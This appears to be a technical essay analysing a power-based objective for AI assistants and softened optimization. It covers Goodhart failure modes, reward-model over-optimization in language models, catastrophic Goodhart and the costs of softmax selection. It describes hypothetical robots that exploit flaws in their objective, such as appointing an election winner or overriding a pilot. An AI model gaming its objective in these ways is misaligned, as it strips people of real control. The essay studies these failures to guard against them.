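Heitzig and Potham's 2026 theory has a similar floor, because a person has always attained at least one possible goal and so never has less than 0 bits. (In the 2025 version, individual power could fall to −log₂ k, which is also finite.) The theorem, however, depends on the floor of the power that the metric misses. A world with finitely many states has a worst state, so the harm to that power is limited too, but the worst state might be one in which nobody can choose anything.

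The assumption about competition for resources is more doubtful. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot gains nothing from an omitted attribute except by using it up. But many things missing from a list of human goals would still help people attain the goals on it. For example, a robot whose list doesn't mention sleep could still protect people's sleep, because exhausted people attain less. The theorem therefore applies best to aspects of power that don't contribute to measured power, or to amounts of an aspect beyond what measured power requires. Ben's independence from Ann and the ability to form one's own goals are plausible cases.

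The theorem also assumes that the robot eventually maximizes its objective as far as possible, so it doesn't cover a robot that is too weak to do this or a soft one that often chooses not to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't propose randomness as a remedy, though. They show that a robot does no harm if it keeps every omitted attribute constant while it improves the others. They also show that a person can keep improving the outcome by regularly updating the objective to include the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and does not interfere with the updates. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

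In the example with 14 units, suppose the person starts with x = 3 and y = 7, and four units are unused. A robot that had to leave y alone would add the four units to x and reach the best total of 6 bits. But the designers would have to identify y to protect it.

A finite β does not ensure that the robot stops before it reaches the maximum, although the early rise in utility in the recommendation example suggests that it should. At β = 5, spending all 14 units on x is still the single most likely choice, with a probability of 33%.

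### Four kinds of failure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it in 2018, and the cases above involve different ones.

In *regressional* failure, a measure equals the true quantity plus some error, so the highest-scoring option tends to be overestimated. Ordinary estimation errors in the robot's action scores cause this kind of failure.

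In an *extremal* failure, a measure tracks the true quantity in familiar conditions but not at the extremes. The robot can raise measured and unmeasured power together while some of the 14 units are unused, and the two conflict only once the units run out. The menu of 54 options is also an extremal failure if the robot learned how people choose by watching them use short menus.

The election is a case of *causal* failure. Reliability is normally a sign of power, because people who control an outcome can usually rely on it. But when the robot makes the outcome reliable by appointing a winner, people gain no control over it.

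In *adversarial* failure, someone manipulates the measure, which they could do by splitting a favoured goal into many variants. The inequality aversion in Heitzig and Potham's metric also gives people an incentive to appear powerless. At ξ = 1, an extra bit for a person who seems to have 1 bit reduces the total penalty four times as much as an extra bit for a person with 3 bits.

Optimizing less is a natural response to extremal failure, where problems begin only at high scores. It helps much less in the election example, because cancelling the election scores higher than holding it, so even weak optimization favours cancelling. With one step left and ξ, η and ρ set to 1, a soft-maximizing robot with β = 5 would still favour appointing the winner over holding the election by 25 to 1.

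### Experience with earlier empowerment objectives

Experiments with simpler measures show that omissions of this kind cause harm. In the grid experiments by Yang and colleagues, the measure omitted a bystander's options, and helping the user often disempowered the bystander. Heitzig and Potham include everyone's power in their metric, which avoids that omission as long as the world model represents everyone as a person. Anyone it leaves out would be in the bystander's position, and they expect that identifying who counts as human will cause difficulties in very large settings.

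An earlier experiment, by Du and colleagues in 2020, revealed a different problem. They trained an assistant to help people land a simulated spacecraft. When they gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air can still go to many places and landing uses up those options. Critics of empowerment objectives have drawn the general conclusion that people often want to use up their options by committing to something, and that an assistant that only preserves options will get in their way.

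This objection applies less to Heitzig and Potham's metric, because it counts the goals that people can attain. A pilot who can never land cannot attain any goal that requires landing, so permanent hovering would score badly.

The metric also works better in a stranger case. Suppose everything a person types passes through a cipher they can't understand, and the output determines the state of the world. The older, information-based measure would assign this person enormous empowerment because each keystroke affects what happens. But the person can't aim at any particular result, so their goal-attainment capability would be close to zero for almost every goal.

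These improvements weaken the premise that the metric omits something important. But researchers found the earlier omissions by building or imagining systems that exploited them. Heitzig and Potham call for independent critics to scrutinize their approach in a similar way. Their grid experiment could not reveal such an omission, because the goals counted by the metric included every option that mattered to the simulated person.

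### Whether this metric is less fragile than a utility function

A defender of full maximization could argue that several features of the metric already protect against extreme outcomes. A single goal can never add more than 1 to the sum that determines a person's power, whereas in an ordinary utility function one enormous gain can outweigh the loss of everything else. Heitzig and Potham point out that this limit also rules out "utility monsters", hypothetical beings whose huge utility outweighs everyone else's. The metric favors reliability and penalizes inequality, which discourages the robot from gambling with people's options or concentrating power in a few hands.

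The metric's breadth is probably its best protection, because a robot that must keep thousands of different goals attainable has to preserve whatever people need to attain them. This makes the metric less fragile than a utility function that rewards only a few things, which a robot could maximize by using up nearly everything else. It is not obviously less fragile than an equally broad utility function.

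The other features protect less than they seem to. Inequality aversion protects the least powerful only in terms of measured power, so it does nothing for Ben if the metric barely captures his dependence on Ann. In the election, the preference for reliability causes the problem. Limiting how much the metric can gain doesn't limit how much unmeasured power the robot will give up for that gain. The example with 14 units has strongly diminishing returns, but the fully maximizing robot still gives up a whole bit of unmeasured power for the last 0.1 bits.

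Diminishing returns do affect a soft robot's choices. At β = 5, it is only 1.4 times as likely to spend 14 units on x as 13, because the two scores are close. The shape of the metric therefore offers some protection against small gains with large hidden harms, but only if the robot doesn't always choose the highest-scoring option.

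## When softer selection reduces the damage, and when it does not

How much protection softness gives depends on how the robot's scores go wrong. For each plan on the robot's list of possible actions, write

Q = V + X

where V is the long-term power that people would really have and X is the error in the score, both in bits. The error can come from a faulty world model or from an aspect of power that the metric misses. The robot sees only Q.

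### Normal errors

Suppose that V and X vary independently from plan to plan, each following a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 bit². The variance of Q is then 2. When the soft rule weights the plans by 2^(βQ), the average score rises by 2 × ln 2 × β, or about 1.39β bits. Real power rises by half as much, about 0.69β bits, and the rest of the apparent gain is error. For a million plans, the averages are:

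| How the robot chooses | Rise in score | Rise in real power |
|---|---|---|
| At random (β = 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Softly, β = 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Softly, β = 2 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Softly, β = 3 | 4.16 | 2.08 |
| Full maximization | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The formula works only while the list contains enough plans with such high scores. With a million plans, it is accurate at β = 3 but breaks down around β = 5, where the soft rule mostly picks from the few highest-scoring plans.

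At every setting, people get only half the gain that the robot predicted. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, or the optimizer's curse. But real power still rises with β, so softening only loses value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves more generally that, with independent normal errors X, the expected gain in real power V is always the same fraction of the apparent gain, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If the errors had nine times the variance of real power, only a tenth of the apparent gain would be real, but the plan with the highest score would still have the highest expected real power.

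*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that the standard remedy for the disappointment is a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards typical values, more strongly the noisier the score is. In the example above, this halves every score. The robot's predictions become accurate, but the ranking of the plans stays the same. The gaps between scores also halve, so the robot chooses as if β were half as large, and people end up with less power than before.

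Correcting the scores does improve the choice when some are noisier than others. Suppose the robot makes almost no errors about familiar plans, while its errors about novel plans have a variance of 9. A familiar plan with a score of 3 bits is worth 3 bits, but a novel plan with a score of 6 is worth only 0.6 on average. At β = 5, the robot is about 33,000 times as likely to choose the novel plan if it uses the raw scores, but about 4,000 times as likely to choose the familiar one if it uses the corrected scores. Changing β could not reverse the preference in this way. However, the robot would have to know how large its errors are. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can trust such an estimate for plans that a strong search has picked because they look good under the same assumptions.

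### One overrated plan in a million

Now suppose a million plans would all leave people with the same power, but the robot overrates one of them by 10 bits. That plan has a weight of 2^(10β), and the others have a combined weight of 999,999. At β = 5, the robot picks the overrated plan in all but about one in a billion draws. At β = 2 it picks that plan 51% of the time, and at β = 1 only 0.1% of the time.

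Each doubling of the number of alternatives offsets 1/β bits of a plan's advantage. At β = 5, a million alternatives protect against a plan being overrated by up to about 4 bits, and a hundred alternatives protect against up to 1.3 bits.

Softness therefore helps most when many good plans score just below a bad one. Suppose 100 good plans have the same score, and a bad plan scores 0.5 bits higher but would actually reduce people's power by 3 bits. A fully maximizing robot always takes the bad plan. At β = 5, a soft robot takes it about 5% of the time, which reduces the average loss from 3 bits to 0.16 bits.

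Larger errors are harder to deal with, because a β low enough to ignore them also ignores most real improvements. Return to the million plans, and suppose that 1,000 of them really are 4 bits better than the rest. The robot rates these correctly but still overrates one ordinary plan by 10 bits:

| How the robot chooses | Takes the overrated plan | Takes a better plan | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
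| At random (β = 0) | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.004 bits |
| Softly, β = 1 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.06 |
| Softly, β = 2 | 45.5% | 11.1% | 0.44 |
| Softly, β = 3 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| Softly, β = 5 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| Full maximization | 100% | 0% | 0 |

With the best possible value of β, about 1.9, the robot gains 0.45 of the available 4 bits. If the overrated plan also took away 3 bits of real power, a robot with β = 2 would leave people almost 1 bit worse off on average. If the designers instead capped every score at 4 bits above the ordinary level, a robot that fully maximized the capped score, breaking ties at random, would gain almost the whole 4 bits, but the designers would have to know where to put the cap.

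Whether a finite β helps depends on the size of the errors and on how many good alternatives the robot has, so it is not a safeguard in itself.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A robot will usually make errors of many sizes. Their distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. For example, suppose the robot overrates a plan by more than x bits with probability 1/x³, while real power still follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Almost every very high score then comes from a huge error about an ordinary plan, because huge errors are much more common than huge amounts of real power. Plans that score above 20 bits have on average only 0.15 bits more real power than a typical plan. For plans that score above 100 bits, the advantage is 0.03 bits.

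Softening doesn't solve this problem, because the soft rule's weights grow exponentially with the score. Only one plan in 216,000 has an error above 60 bits, but at β = 0.5 such an error multiplies the plan's weight by at least a billion. With heavy-tailed errors and a long enough list of plans, the largest errors dominate the choice at any β above zero.

A power metric is less exposed to heavy-tailed errors than many other scores, because its error in bits is bounded in a finite world and its logarithms compress large errors. Suppose the robot overestimates the effective number of goals a person can attain by a factor of more than k with probability 1/k². It then overestimates by more than tenfold for one plan in 100, and by more than a thousandfold for one in a million. In bits, the chance of an error above x is 2^(−2x), so the distribution is no longer heavy-tailed.

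But an exponential tail still limits β. For one person with one step left (and ξ, η and ρ set to 1), an error of x bits multiplies a plan's weight by 2^(βx). If β is below 2, larger errors become rarer faster than their weights grow, so the extremes have little influence, but above 2 the largest overestimates dominate. The example of one overrated plan in a million lies almost exactly at this boundary, since 10 bits is a factor of 1,024, and 1,024 squared is about a million.

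Small oversights can cause large errors in the metric because it penalizes bad outcomes so heavily. Suppose a plan gives people 10 bits of power but has a 1% chance of leaving them with none. Its correct score is 6.5 bits. If the world model omits the risk, the robot overrates the plan by 3.5 bits. At β = 5, it would be about 180,000 times as likely to choose this plan as an identical one whose risk it had recognized.

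### A penalty for leaving the baseline

Developers of language models use a related form of softness in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Because these predictions are sometimes wrong, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, which serves as the baseline. For a finite list of responses, the best policy under this penalty is the softmax rule with a baseline, p₀ · 2^(βQ), where 1/β is the weight of the penalty. Results about the penalty therefore also apply to softmax.

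Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty offers no guarantee if the baseline policy's rewards are heavy-tailed. Some policy can reach any average reward, however high, while staying within any limit on divergence, however small. It behaves almost exactly like the baseline but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

For example, suppose a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A policy that gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average by at least 10, and it diverges from the baseline by only about 0.2 bits. A policy that gets a reward above a million in 1 in 100,000 cases also raises the average by at least 10, with a divergence of 0.0004 bits. If the rewards were normal with a variance of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 72 bits.

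If the true value of the outputs is light-tailed, a policy this close to the baseline earns an enormous reward but has almost the same true value as the baseline. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem assumes that the average reward under the baseline is finite, but not that the errors are independent of true value. In the version for language models, each step adds a token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, which could still produce real improvement. They add that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A finite set of outputs always has bounded rewards, so in practice the question is whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that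 matters.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that harder selection is better under stricter conditions, as it is in the normal case. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty towards zero raises true value without limit.

Light tails alone are not enough, as one of their examples shows. True value is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for plans whose true value is between −1 and 1, and zero for all other plans. The scores are right on average at every level of true value, but a score above 5 is almost 19,000 times as likely to belong to a mediocre plan with a large error as to a plan whose true value is above 5. Stricter selection therefore keeps selecting plans whose true value is at most 1.

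### Over-optimization in language models

In their grid experiment, Heitzig and Potham set β to 5 "to avoid over-optimization", and they cite Gao and colleagues on that risk. Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as selection against an imperfect reward model becomes stronger. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

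They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original model, the following formulas fitted the gold score well:

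- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. According to this formula, the gain peaks halfway to the distance where it returns to zero. If the gain peaked at n = 100, it would not return to zero until n reached about 5 million, so moderate over-optimization still leaves much of the benefit.

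Larger reward models withstood more optimization, and more training data also helped. The divergence penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

The fall in the gold score rules out the simple case of independent normal errors, in which true value always rises with the score. Heavy tails are one possible explanation, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two publicly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used one of the models to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. A search for sequences with extreme rewards also found none that would allow catastrophic Goodhart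 at a small divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 19 bits. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors and true quality depend on each other, so that the responses the reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

Over-optimization also occurs with *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes how often a judge prefers the responses of models trained this way. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

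The closest experimental counterpart to the robot's rule is soft best-of-n sampling. The language model again writes n responses, but one is then chosen at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. As n grows, this approaches the softmax rule with the language model as the baseline. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward falls short of its limit by a fraction of at most M/(M + n). M is at most 2^β − 1, so at β = 5, about 300 samples are enough to come within 10% of the limit.

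*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and ordinary best-of-n. A language model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts from a dataset designed to expose safety weaknesses, and another language model judged the true quality of the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and softer selection reduced the fall. With a strong reward model, softness was much less necessary. The experiment used only one small language model and one set of prompts, but its results agree with the paper's theory that hard selection has the better bound if the reward model is perfect, while an intermediate β can be better if the reward model makes errors.

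An intermediate β trades off two terms in their bound on the loss of true reward. The first is the loss due to softness, which shrinks as β grows. The second depends on a weighted average of the squared reward errors, which equals the ordinary average at β = 0 and approaches the largest squared error as β increases. For the million equally good plans with one overrated by 10 bits, the ordinary average is 0.0001 and the maximum is 100. At β = 5 the weighted average is already 96, so softness at that setting barely lowers the second term.

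Best-of-n has a second safeguard, which plain softmax lacks. Sampling n responses can never make any of them more than n times as likely as it was under the baseline. If the baseline gives the overrated plan a chance of one in a million, a robot that samples 1,000 plans and takes the best will choose it at most 0.1% of the time. (A quantilizer imposes a similar cap.)

The form of the penalty also matters. Aminian and colleagues mention a proposal by Huang and colleagues to use the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than the Kullback–Leibler divergence does. Raising the overrated plan's probability from one in a million to one half gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 9 bits but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. With a penalty weight of ½, which corresponds to β = 2, the best policy would take the overrated plan about 11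 times in a million under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 51% of the time under the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Under the chi-squared penalty, it would take a plan that really was 10 bits better just as rarely.

### From reward models to a power metric

These experiments make it plausible that selecting harder on an imperfect power metric would eventually reduce real power, but they don't show at what point. Gao and colleagues rescaled the gold rewards to have a variance of 1, so a given strength of selection in their experiments has no obvious equivalent in bits of human power.

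Softer selection also has a better fallback in a language model than in Heitzig and Potham's robot. As β falls, soft best-of-n approaches the ordinary output of a trained model, which is usually sensible. The robot's behavior approaches a uniformly random choice from its list of actions, and nothing ensures that most of those are sensible.

The errors Gao and colleagues studied also differ from an omission in the power metric. In their main experiments, the smaller reward models learned from labels that reflected the gold standard exactly, and more labels brought them closer to it. Those errors resemble mistakes in the robot's world model. The closest counterpart to an aspect of power that the metric omits is a mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Their setup had no such mismatch, and they name this as the study's main limitation. They also considered their models too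 weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can.

Finally, the robot chooses repeatedly, whereas a bad choice in best-of-n spoils one response, which the user can discard. At β = 1, the robot takes the overrated plan in only 0.1% of draws, but if it faced a similar list 1,000 times, it would have a 64% chance of taking such a plan at least once. If the harm were permanent, later choices could not undo it.

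## What softness gives up

Softness means the robot sometimes takes an action other than the best one. Each time it does, people end up with less power than they could have had, even if all the robot's scores are correct. The size of the loss depends on how many actions the robot has, how often it chooses, how quickly the benefits arrive and how many people it serves. The examples below assume correct scores unless noted, and set ξ, η and ρ to 1.

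### The average loss from one choice

For a single choice, the average loss has an upper limit. The soft policy maximizes β · E[Q] + H, where H is its entropy. Always taking the best action gives an entropy of zero and a total of β · max Q. The soft policy's total must be at least as high, so

max Q − E[Q] ≤ H/β ≤ log₂(n)/β

The last step holds because n actions have at most log₂ n bits of entropy. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) contains the identity behind this result. For a Boltzmann policy, E[Q] + H/β equals 1/β times the logarithm of the summed weights. The sum includes the best action's weight, so E[Q] + H/β is never below max Q.

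With 1,024 actions and β = 5, the robot loses at most 2 bits on average. The actual loss is always smaller, because only a uniformly random policy has the full log₂ n bits of entropy, and the soft policy is uniform only if all the scores are equal and there is nothing to lose. The worst case is one in which all the other actions have the same score, at a particular distance below the best:

| Actions | Upper limit at β = 5 | Largest possible loss | Gap that causes it |
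|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1,024 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| 1 million | 3.99 | 3.02 | 3.31 |

In the middle row, the robot takes the best action only 18% of the time. If the gap were wider, with the other 1,023 actions scoring 5 bits below the best, the average loss would fall to 0.00015 bits because the robot would almost never take them.

These figures average the scores in bits, whereas the metric averages penalties. If β is at least 1, the limit of log₂(n)/β also applies to the loss as the metric measures it. If β is below 1, there is no such limit, because an action's probability falls more slowly than its penalty rises. Suppose β is ½ and the robot has two actions, one 20 bits worse than the other. It takes the worse one about once in 1,000 choices, which lowers the average score by only 0.02 bits. But that action's penalty is about a million times as large.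 The expected penalty therefore rises by a factor of 1,024, a loss of 10 bits.

Losses also build up over time. In *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) give an upper bound on this loss for systems that add up ordinary rewards and discount later ones. Over a whole history, a softmax policy loses at most 1/(1 − γ) times the bound for one choice, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that is 100 times the bound for one choice. The bound grows without limit as the number of actions increases, and they warn that softmax policies "may not be safe to execute".

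Heitzig and Potham's metric adds up penalties rather than rewards measured in bits, so the result doesn't carry over exactly. In their theory, one choice among 1,024 actions at β = 5 can multiply the expected future penalty by up to 2.7. If the harm lasts, the next choice can multiply the penalty again, and ten such choices in a row could lose 14 bits.

Nachum and colleagues prefer a rule that Lee and colleagues had proposed, which rewards a different measure of randomness (Tsallis entropy) and gives low-scoring actions zero probability. At β = 5, a robot using this sparse rule would never take an action that scored 0.2 bits or more below the best. Its average loss on one choice would stay below 0.1 bits however many actions it had. In experiments, learning with the sparse rule worked better than with softmax when there were many actions.

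The sparse rule depends only on differences between scores, so it would keep the invariance that Heitzig and Potham want, but it would break their requirement that a higher score always bring a higher probability. It would also remove most of the protection against errors. In the earlier example of 100 good plans and one harmful plan that scores 0.5 bits higher, softmax at β = 5 picks the harmful plan 5% of the time, while the sparse rule would pick it every time.

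### Rare disasters

A small average loss can hide a serious risk. At β = 1, the odds of taking an action that scores 10 bits below the best are 1 to 1,024. If the robot faces the same choice 1,000 times, it has a 62% chance of taking that action at least once. The risk falls quickly as β rises:

| β | Chance per step | Over 1,000 steps | Over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 62% | almost 100% |
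| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 61% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in a billion |

At β = 5, the chance of taking any disastrous action over 1,000 steps is about one in a million, even if there are a million such actions instead of one.

But these figures assume that the disaster lowers the score by 10 bits, and something terrible for a person can lower it by far less. If the only person in the world has eight options and loses all but one, the score falls by at most 3 bits. At β = 5, the odds of an action with a 3-bit drop are 1 to 32,768 at each step. That gives a 3% chance over 1,000 steps, 26% over 10,000 and 95% over 100,000. A system that made one choice per second would reach 100,000 steps in just over a day. A fully maximizing robot with the same correct scores would never take such an action.

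### Delay

Softness also makes the robot hesitate. Suppose it can give a person one more bit of power for the rest of a very long history, which halves the penalty per step from u to u/2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total future penalty is 50u if the robot acts at once and u + 0.99 × 50u, or 50.5u, if it waits one step. The ratio is 1.01, so waiting is worse by log₂ 1.01, or 0.014 bits. At β = 5, the odds in favour of acting at once are only 1.05 to 1.

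This calculation assumes that the robot is certain to act at the next step. If the calculation allows for the chance that the robot will wait again, the loss from waiting is 0.027 bits, and the robot acts 52% of the time. It then takes an average of 1.9 steps to do what a fully maximizing robot does in one.

The delay is minor if there is only one way to wait, but with 1,000 harmless ways to pass the time, the robot takes the useful action at less than 1% of steps and needs 116 steps on average to do so. People then lose about 0.6 bits of long-term power compared with immediate action. The delay shrinks when the benefit is larger. For a lasting gain of 10 bits and one way to wait, the odds in favour of acting are at least 180,000 to 1.

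Suppose the designers split each time step into ten and adjust the discount factor so that it is still 0.99 over the original step. Waiting for one short step then loses about 0.0014 bits, so the robot is even less likely to act promptly. This does little harm if the useful action takes only one short step, because the robot soon gets another chance.

The loss is greater for tasks that need many short steps. Suppose the one-bit gain lies at the end of a corridor that the robot could once cross in one move but that now takes at least ten. At each point the robot can go forward or back, and at the start a backward move leaves it where it is. Even if it allows for its own later wandering, it goes forward only 50% to 53% of the time. It needs about 85 short moves on average, or 8.5 of the original steps, compared with 1.9 before the designers split each step into ten.

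Finer steps also give the robot more chances to make a disastrous mistake. If each of 1,000 steps is split into ten shorter ones, and the action that scores 10 bits lower is available at every shorter step, then at β = 1 the chance that the robot takes it at least once rises from 62% to 99.99%.

The robot could avoid wandering by choosing a whole plan at the start and keeping to it. But the number of plans grows exponentially with their length (ten moves, each forward or back, make 1,024 plans), so this brings back the problem of large action lists. The designers would also have to decide when the robot may abandon a plan that is going badly.

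Heitzig and Potham did not compare their robot's speed in the grid experiment with that of a fully maximizing robot, so their result does not show how much time their robot lost by hesitating.

### Large populations

The larger the population, the less one person's loss affects the soft robot's choice. Suppose everyone has 10 bits of power, and one of two otherwise equivalent actions permanently leaves one person with no choice at all. Each person with 10 bits adds a penalty of 1/1,024, and a person with no choice adds 1. The harmful action therefore multiplies the total penalty by 1 + 1,023/N, where N is the number of people:

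| People | Loss of score | Odds against the harmful action at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 bits | 12 billion to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 34 to 1 |
| 1 million | 0.0015 | 1.005 to 1 |
| 8 billion | 0.0000002 | 1.0000006 to 1 |

In a world of eight billion people, the robot is almost as likely to take the harmful action as the harmless one. If it faced 1,000 such choices, each involving a different person, it would strip about 500 people of all power. An action would lower the score by a whole bit only if it stripped about 7.8 million people of all power at once, and the soft robot would still take that action about 3% of the time.

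A fully maximizing robot would always choose the harmless action, but only because the two actions are otherwise equivalent. If the harmful action also gave everyone else 0.0000002 bits, the gain would roughly cancel the victim's loss. With a slightly larger gain, the fully maximizing robot would choose the harmful action too, because tiny benefits to billions of people would outweigh the victim's loss on the metric.

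Raising β is a poor way to fix the soft rule. β would have to be about 54 million to make the odds 1,000 to 1 against the harmful action in a population of eight billion. The robot would then treat a difference of a millionth of a bit as decisive, and would lose almost all of the softness meant to protect people from errors in the metric.

Increasing the inequality aversion, ξ, works better. The victim's loss dominates the total once ξ times the typical person's power exceeds log₂ N, which is about 33 for eight billion people. If people have 10 bits each, ξ must be above 3.3. At ξ = 4, the designers could lower β to 1.25, which leaves the effective exponent at 5 and the robot's treatment of a single person unchanged. The odds against the harmful action would be about 470 to 1. But if people had only 3 bits each, the same protection would require ξ above 11.

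A smaller world model would also help. Heitzig and Potham consider two robots that each model a separate group of people, because a single model of everyone would often take too much computation. A robot that models ten people would take far more care not to disempower one of them than a robot that models the whole world, but it would ignore everyone outside its group. When an action affects both groups, Heitzig and Potham have the robots combine their estimates, which again reduces the weight of each person's loss.

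The designers could instead apply softmax directly to the penalties. With weights of e^(−5D), where D is the expected penalty, and one step left, the odds against the harmful action would be 148 to 1 whatever the population size. But Heitzig and Potham used ratios so that multiplying every penalty by the same factor wouldn't change the probabilities, and this rule lacks that invariance. Their rule gives the invariance priority over responding to one person's absolute loss, which conflicts with it.

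### Allowing for its own mistakes

A soft robot can reduce some of these losses by staying out of situations where a mistake would be disastrous, as in Heitzig and Potham's example of boxes and switches. Most of the switches have labels that only the robot can read. The robot keeps these switches, because handing over ones that the person can't use would only delay the next box. It therefore ends up with more power than the person without having sought it.

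A simplified version with one box shows how the risk of flipping a destructive switch by mistake affects the robot's decision. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power, and opening the box would raise this to 4. The box also contains 100 switches, each of which would leave the person with no choice. After opening the box, the robot either does nothing or flips one switch.

At β = 2, the robot would flip a switch 28% of the time, so opening the box scores 1.6 bits, compared with 3 for leaving it closed. At β = 5, it would flip one about once in 10,000 times, and opening the box scores almost 4 bits. Opening the box is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 15. That allows one dangerous switch at β = 1, 18 at β = 2 and about 75,000 at β = 5.

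The variant that Heitzig and Potham suggest, with a small β for scores and a larger one for actions, is meant to make the robot wary of its own later mistakes while it makes fewer of them. For the single box, the options compare as follows:

| β for scores | β for actions | Opens the box | Chance of disaster | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13% | 3.6% | 2.73 bits |
| 5 | 5 | 97% | 0.009% | 3.95 |
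| 2 | 5 | 0.8% | 0.00008% | 3.01 |
| Full maximization | Full maximization | 100% | 0 | 4 |

The variant makes disaster more than 100 times less likely than using β = 5 throughout, but it gives up nearly all of the extra bit to reduce a risk that was already small. It would be worthwhile if opening the box were more dangerous than the robot's world model predicts. With an additional 10% risk of disaster that the model omits, people would have 3.00 bits under the variant and 2.69 under β = 5 throughout.

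The variant works badly when the robot can't avoid the dangerous situation. Suppose a person has 3 bits of power at every step of a very long history, and at each step the robot can either leave things as they are or permanently remove all the person's choices. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that uses β = 5 throughout takes the harmful action at about 1 step in 29,000. The variant, which calculates scores with β = 1 and acts with β = 5, takes it 48% of the time.

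This happens because the scores are then computed for a robot that will soon do the harm anyway. Sparing the person now seems only to delay the harm briefly, which is worth 0.025 bits, so even a fairly decisive robot has little reason to do it. The β for actions would have to be about 390 to bring the odds back to 1,000 to 1. Full maximization at the moment of choice would also solve the problem, but it would remove the softness.

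The same effect can trap a robot that uses one value of β for everything. In this example, the harmful action stays rare as long as β is above about 4.2. At β = 4, the robot's expected future mistakes make the present one seem less important and therefore more likely. This in turn lowers the value of sparing the person at the step before. At the start of a history of several thousand steps, the robot takes the harmful action 48% of the time. With ten harmful actions instead of one, the same thing happens at β = 5, and the robot takes one of them 90% of the time. Slightly lowering β or adding a few more dangerous actions can therefore turn an occasional mistake into normal behaviour.

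### Choosing the degree of maximization

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss agents that optimize less strongly so that they are less likely to exploit flaws in their objectives. They expect a "significant performance cost" because such methods restrict planning and execution everywhere, and they doubt the benefits will justify it.

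This is a judgement for which Shah and colleagues cite no measurement. They name satisficers, which take the first action above some threshold, and quantilizers, but not softmax. They add that most methods of limiting optimization are untested in the most advanced systems. They are more hopeful about training a system only on short-term consequences, while an overseer approves or rejects its longer-term plans. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method can prevent language-model agents from exploiting their reward over several steps.

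Their objection applies to softmax in one respect, since β softens every choice, including those with reliable scores. But the loss varies widely. A robot with five possible moves loses at most 0.21 bits per choice at β = 5, which could be acceptable in exchange for some protection against error. A robot that chooses among a million messages, or acts on behalf of billions of people, loses far more at the same β.

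The choice of β balances the risk of taking actions that the metric rates as disempowering against the risk of taking actions that only seem empowering. Heitzig and Potham (2026) compare this balance to the trade-off between exploring new actions and exploiting known ones. The comparison fits errors in the world model, which the robot can discover by trying an action, better than it fits aspects of power that the metric leaves out.

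Softmax is crude even as a method of exploration. At β = 5, the robot tries an action that scores 3 bits below the best about 33,000 times less often than the best one, so it rarely discovers that it has badly underrated an action.

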